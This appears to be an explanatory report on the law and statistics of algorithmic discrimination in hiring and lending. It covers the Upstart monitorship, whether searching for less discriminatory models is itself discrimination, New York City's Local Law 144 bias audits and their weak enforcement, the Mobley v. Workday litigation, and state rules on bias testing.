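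So far Cen and colleagues have tested the formula only on synthetic data, where it worked even when some of its assumptions did not hold. It could work less well on real applicant data. Courts have refused to accept hypothetical or speculative alternatives, and a judge might see an extrapolated line on a graph as one. For now, the method seems more useful for deciding whether to demand a full search than for winning outright at the third step.

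### The Upstart monitorship

The best-documented search for a less discriminatory version of a commercial model comes from lending. Upstart uses machine learning to decide who gets a loan and at what price, and its model has used information about borrowers' education. After civil rights groups raised concerns, the company agreed in December 2020 to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine the model as an independent monitor. Using the monitor's public reports, Black and colleagues describe the results. Two of them advised the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a party to the agreement, so they were not neutral.

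The monitor found that the model approved black applicants at a significantly lower rate than white ones. Upstart replied that the model served a valid purpose, predicting which borrowers would default or repay early. The monitor then trained models on different subsets of the original inputs and adjusted the settings that control training. It would not recommend a model that created a new disparity for another protected group.

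The monitor used the uncertainty in Upstart's error measure to decide what counted as equal performance. It estimated that the original model's true performance had a 68% chance of being within 10 points of its average on that measure, and a 95% chance of being within 20. It reasoned that if Upstart was willing to use a model whose performance could vary that much, an alternative within the same range ought to be acceptable. One alternative stayed within 10 points and significantly reduced the disparities for black and Hispanic applicants. Another reduced them further but fell outside the 10-point range, though still within 20.

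Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying that it "would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models". The monitorship ended in 2024 without agreement on this point, though both sides asked regulators for guidance. The search had taken almost two years, and Upstart had already replaced the original model by the time the monitor reported its alternatives.

Upstart had a reasonable objection to the monitor's test, even if the particular alternatives were good enough. The test used the uncertainty in one model's performance, which differs from the uncertainty in the difference between two models. The invented employer's original model has an accuracy of 71.0%, plus or minus 2.3 points, so a model with 69.0% falls within that range. But if the two models give different predictions for 60 employees and the original is right about 45 of them, χ² is 14, and the alternative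 is almost certainly worse. The monitor's range would also be wider for a company with less data, so that company would have to accept a larger loss in performance.

The company's position could still be wrong, because a reliable loss of accuracy can be too small to matter, and only Upstart could say how much money that loss would cost. A better test would combine a paired comparison with a maximum acceptable loss in dollars, agreed before anyone sees the candidate models.

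Lenders now have less reason to run such searches. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used to tell lenders to look for alternatives, but the present administration is sceptical of disparate-impact liability altogether.

### Whether the search is itself discrimination

An employer that trains several models, checks how each treats black and white applicants, and picks one partly on that basis has taken race into account. Someone whom a rejected model would have recommended might argue that this is disparate treatment, and would probably cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which New Haven abandoned a selection procedure because of its racial results.

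Black and colleagues reply that *Ricci* differs in its timing. The firefighters had already taken the exam, and some had spent considerable time and money preparing for it. The Supreme Court stressed their "high, and justified, expectations" that the city would use the results. Nobody has such an expectation about a model that has never scored an applicant. The Court also said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to offer people of every race a fair opportunity. It seemed to approve of consulting extra minority firefighters while writing the questions, for example.

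In a typical search, the developer compares models on past records. None of the models uses race as an input, and each treats applicants with the same inputs identically. Black and colleagues distinguish this kind of search from the admissions policies in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), where the Court found that race had tipped decisions about individual applicants. They add that when several models perform equally well, choosing one does not displace a better-qualified applicant.

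This reply is convincing for an ordinary search before a model goes into use, but less so in edge cases. If the invented employer had told 550 people they had passed and then switched to the model without distance, 25 of them would lose their places because of the racial results. That is uncomfortably close to what New Haven did. The argument that nobody is displaced also weakens as the tolerance grows, because the chosen model may then be measurably worse. The approving passage in *Ricci* was about designing a fair test, and the Court did not consider an employer that generates hundreds of tests and keeps the one with the best racial balance.

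In its 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel warned about race-based decisions, which makes the question more pressing. Yet Justice Scalia, on whom the Office relied, wrote that states could undo the effects of past discrimination without racial classifications, for example by making it easier for new businesses to compete. A search that removes an unnecessary distance requirement looks more like that than like a quota. An employer can reduce the risk by searching before it scores any applicants, keeping group data out of training, and recording the business reasons for its choice.

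### Whether the search removes proxies

A search selects models by the size of the gap, so it may leave a proxy in place. Suppose the invented alternative drops distance, but other inputs, such as travel time by bus, partly replace it and explain the whole remaining gap. The model would then recommend about 39% of nearby applicants and 27% of distant ones, compared with 41% and 20% before. Distant applicants would be better off but still face a penalty, which would be harder to detect because no input is named "distance".

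The search could also lead to a model that keeps the full penalty but offsets it elsewhere, as the credit for former warehouse workers did, or one that adds a new proxy, as in Lipton and colleagues' hair-length example. The developer should therefore repeat the proxy tests on the chosen model and check how it treats distant applicants within each group.

Biased labels cause a more serious problem. If supervisors underrate group B, dropping distance lowers measured accuracy partly because the model gets worse at predicting their biased ratings. A tight tolerance would then rule out the model without the proxy and keep the one with it, and the search would appear to prove that no good alternative exists. Black and colleagues accept this limit. They think companies should abandon models built on thoroughly tainted records, such as those used to screen tenants, and should not be able to defend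 them by pointing to a search.

Changing what the model predicts may reduce disparities more than changing its inputs. Black and colleagues describe research on how the US tax authority could choose people to audit. When researchers predicted how much income people had failed to report, instead of whether they had failed to report any, the recommended audits shifted away from black and lower-income taxpayers. The invented employer could similarly predict packing speed instead of ratings. It could not compare the two models' accuracy directly, because the 75% is for predicting speed and the 71% is for predicting ratings. It would have to judge both models by something neither was trained to predict, such as how many orders each new employee gets wrong.

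## Audits required by law and audits fought over in court

In July 2023 New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which requires employers to have an outside auditor test their hiring software for adverse impact and to publish the results. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit brought by job applicants, the two sides are still fighting over the data that such a test would need.

### How Local Law 144 works

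The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), an employer can't use an "automated employment decision tool" unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and notified candidates.

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if a computer chose at least some of the inputs or their weights. An earlier version of the rules covered only models that developers had refined through cross-validation or separate training and test data. Paul Hastings' *The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Final Rules* notes that DCWP dropped this condition, which brought more tools under the law.

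The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DCWP considers this requirement met only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached another way. An employer whose recruiters read the résumé alongside the score can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply, and outsiders can't easily check.

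The auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For yes-or-no results, the auditor calculates impact ratios as under the Uniform Guidelines. For scores, the auditor uses a scoring rate, which *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023) describes as the share of a group scoring above the median for the whole sample.

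The median is an odd cut-off for testing a selective employer. If the invented employer's scores follow the bell curves described earlier, about 536 of the 1,000 people in group A (53.6%) and 214 of the 500 in group B (42.8%) score above the median. The ratio of these rates is 0.80, compared with 0.75 at the employer's real cut-off and 0.60 if recruiters read only the top 130 names.

Employers also have some choice over which data an audit uses. Morgan Lewis' *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Law* (2023) explains that an employer can rely on an audit that uses other employers' records if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. If the two sites in the earlier pooling example belonged to different employers, a single audit of both would let the first employer post a ratio of 1.00, even though its own ratio is 0.75.

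The posted summary has to include the number of applicants in each group, the rates and the ratios. According to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*, it must also give the number of people whose group is unknown. The auditor doesn't have to test for statistical significance, examine the inputs, compare scores with job performance or look for a less discriminatory alternative. The audit doesn't cover age or disability.

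For the distance model, the public would see rates of 40% and 30% and a ratio of 0.75, with no mention of distance. A reader could calculate the z of 3.79 from the posted counts. But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so the employer could post these results and keep using the model, though the ordinary discrimination laws would still apply.

### Compliance and enforcement

Early compliance looked poor. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because an employer without a covered tool has nothing to post. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, perhaps because the tools were good or because employers with bad results did not publish them.

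In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reported that the audit called this enforcement "ineffective". DiNapoli's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

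DCWP had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a comptroller's newsletter republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Complaints are a poor way to find such employers because applicants rarely know that software has screened them. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that the city also sent some complaints to the wrong place.

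Mills gives the fines as up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, with each day of unlawful use counted separately. A year of daily use could cost an employer more than half a million dollars, but an employer that expects no inspection has little reason to worry about the fines.

DCWP has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees, but neither step changes what auditors must calculate.

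### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He graduated in 1995 from Morehouse College, which is historically black. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software to collect and screen applications, and that all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

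Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint against Workday in January 2024, objecting that it was unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools is allegedly discriminatory" (quoted in Proskauer, 2024). Mobley then filed a more detailed complaint. The EEOC supported him, citing guidance on adverse impact that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

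#### The vendor as the employers' agent

Workday argued that, as a software vendor, it was not covered by the discrimination statutes. But those statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (Lin, US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting applicants.

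She contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and rejects everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent because its program plays no part in deciding whom to hire, whereas Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's tools do.

Lin also asked about a vendor that secretly builds a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically black college. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Without the agent theory, it seemed nobody would be liable.

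Lin let the disparate-impact claims proceed but dismissed the claim that Workday intentionally discriminated. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, knowing that a policy harms a group is not enough to establish intent. She accepted, for purposes of the motion, that the software could have inferred Mobley's race and age from his college and graduation year.

His 100 rejections were enough at this stage because a complaint only has to be plausible. They would not prove much at trial, because Workday handles so many applicants that some are bound to get long runs of rejections. According to the plaintiffs' figures, reported in BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If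 every application had that chance independently, about one person in 2,700 would get 100 rejections in a row. For someone with a 3% chance each time, the odds would be about one in 20.

#### The age-discrimination collective

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over that they could join the age claim as a collective action, which resembles a class action except that people have to opt in. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the relevant period, and that the group could run to hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that the number was large because the alleged discrimination was widespread. More than 15,000 people have joined.

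The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) limits the collective to people who were "denied employment recommendations". Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application without recommending the person. The employer must also have received that result, unless the software rejected the applicant automatically. Judge Lin left open which scores count as a denied recommendation. One tool, Candidate Skills Match, rates applicants as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She thought a "low" could qualify but did not decide whether a "good" would.

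#### The rulings and filings of 2026

On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, even for applicants who live outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she also treated Workday as directly liable for its own conduct under that law. The plaintiffs therefore don't first have to show that a particular employer was liable.

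The same ruling allowed one plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, to proceed with a claim about proxies for disability. Lin had dismissed her claim in March because the complaint did not say how the software could detect either condition, according to Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. The new version alleges that such tools can detect medical leave and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. A model could plausibly learn about someone's health this way, but nobody has yet shown that Workday's tools do.

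In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked her to break up the age collective. It argued that for most of the 15,000 people there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

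### One vendor and hundreds of employers

Workday's best argument is probably that there is no single practice to test. Besides Candidate Skills Match, the dispute covers Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch, which suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday says two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

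Lin's 2025 order lets the plaintiffs rely on an overall disparity, without showing a gap at every employer, if they trace it to a common system. Plaintiffs suing a national chain can similarly use national figures even if some regions show no gap. The ruling was preliminary, and Workday can now present evidence that its tools do not work as one system.

Pooling vacancies into overall figures can also create a false gap, for example if older people tend to apply for more competitive jobs. A Mantel–Haenszel test across vacancies would avoid this. It should use scores instead of hires, because recruiters may have their own preferences about age.

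Workday says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence for either side, because when employers make one offer for every 13 applications, most applicants will be rejected or hear nothing whether or not AI is used.

Comparing interview rates at employers that use an AI screening feature with rates at employers that don't can help show whether the feature is responsible for an age gap. Suppose employers with the feature switched on interview 10% of younger applicants and 7% of older ones. If employers without it have the same rates, the feature probably isn't responsible for the gap. If they interview 10% and 9.5%, the feature looks much more likely to be responsible. Following the same employers before and after they switched it on would be better, since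 employers that choose AI screening may differ from those that don't.

All of this requires applicants' ages, and Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include them. The plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse age, and declined to give an opinion on causation. That is a serious gap in an age-discrimination case so close to a hearing on whether the plaintiffs can continue as a group.

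Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation year or work history could stand in for age when the parties identified people to notify. Using graduation year to measure the disparity would be riskier. Some plaintiffs had left signs of their age off their applications, and an expert would have to drop such people or guess their ages. If the software marks down early graduation years, it can do so only for applicants who disclosed them, so dropping the others could make the measured gap larger than the gap for all older applicants.

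Even with good data, the age claim is more vulnerable than the race and sex claims because the federal age statute lets a defendant win by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity.

### Who can see the test results

Workday has tested its tools for bias, but the plaintiffs can't see the results. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the testing data. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, her reasons were that Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice, and Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator.

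Workday can still advertise the testing, because Beeler held that mentioning the existence of tests outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege. A spokesperson told HR Dive that "we rigorously test our products" to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. If Workday wanted to rely on good results at trial, it would normally have to hand them over.

Favorable test results would help Workday argue that its tools cause no overall disparity, but the tests could miss failures at individual employers, as pymetrics' pre-release checks did. Unfavorable results would give the plaintiffs much of what they need to prove a disparity and would show that Workday knew about it, though knowledge alone would not revive the claim of intentional discrimination.

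Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. She did order Workday to produce reports on its own workforce, which uses the same tools. Those reports may show what Workday knew about demographic gaps, but they don't contain the selection rates of hundreds of other employers.

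### State rules on testing

California gives employers the clearest reason to test, although its regulations do not require it. Under those regulations, which the state's Civil Rights Council brought into force on 1 October 2025, a court can consider anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, when weighing a claim or a defence. The quality, scope and date of the testing matter, as do the results and the employer's response to them. Employers must also keep data from automated decision systems for four years.

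Connecticut has a weaker version. Since 1 October 2026, according to Mills, employers there can't defend a discrimination claim by pointing out that they used an automated tool. The state's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing, but testing does not guarantee protection.

Cunningham and Witt (2026) describe Illinois amendments, in force since 1 January 2026, that prohibit discriminatory uses of AI in employment and require employers to give notice. The amendments also bar employers from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group, but they don't require a bias audit.

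Mills describes a Colorado standard of "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the legislature replaced the state's 2024 AI Act in May 2026, so employers can't rely on advice written for the original.

### Who controls an audit

The same impact ratio can come from very different arrangements:

| | Local Law 144 audit | Private test for a vendor's lawyers | Expert analysis in a lawsuit |
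|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the data | Employer or vendor, within the city's rules | The lawyers | Both sides, with a judge settling disputes |
| Who can examine the model | Auditor, if given access, though the ratios don't require it | Vendor's staff and advisers | Experts, as far as the judge allows |
| Who pays | Employer or vendor | Vendor | Each side pays its own expert |
| Who sees the result | Anyone | Usually only the vendor and its lawyers | The court and the parties, and often the public |

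JD Supra's *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date* explains that New York City's rules disqualify an auditor who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, works for the employer, or has a financial interest in it. The rules allow an ordinary fee. An auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to accept the client's choice of data, especially where the rules permit several choices. The city doesn't require the safeguards used in the 2021 pymetrics audit, such as full payment before the auditors delivered their findings.

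An employer that publishes a bad ratio gives rejected applicants the name of the tool, the counts and the disparity, which is most of what the plaintiffs in *Mobley* have spent more than three years trying to get. Publishing the ratio does not by itself make the employer liable. Still, an employer that cared only about avoiding lawsuits would test privately through its lawyers, publish an audit if the numbers were good, and otherwise conclude that the law did not cover its tool. California's rule makes this strategy riskier, because an employer that keeps its tests privileged may look in court much like one that never tested.
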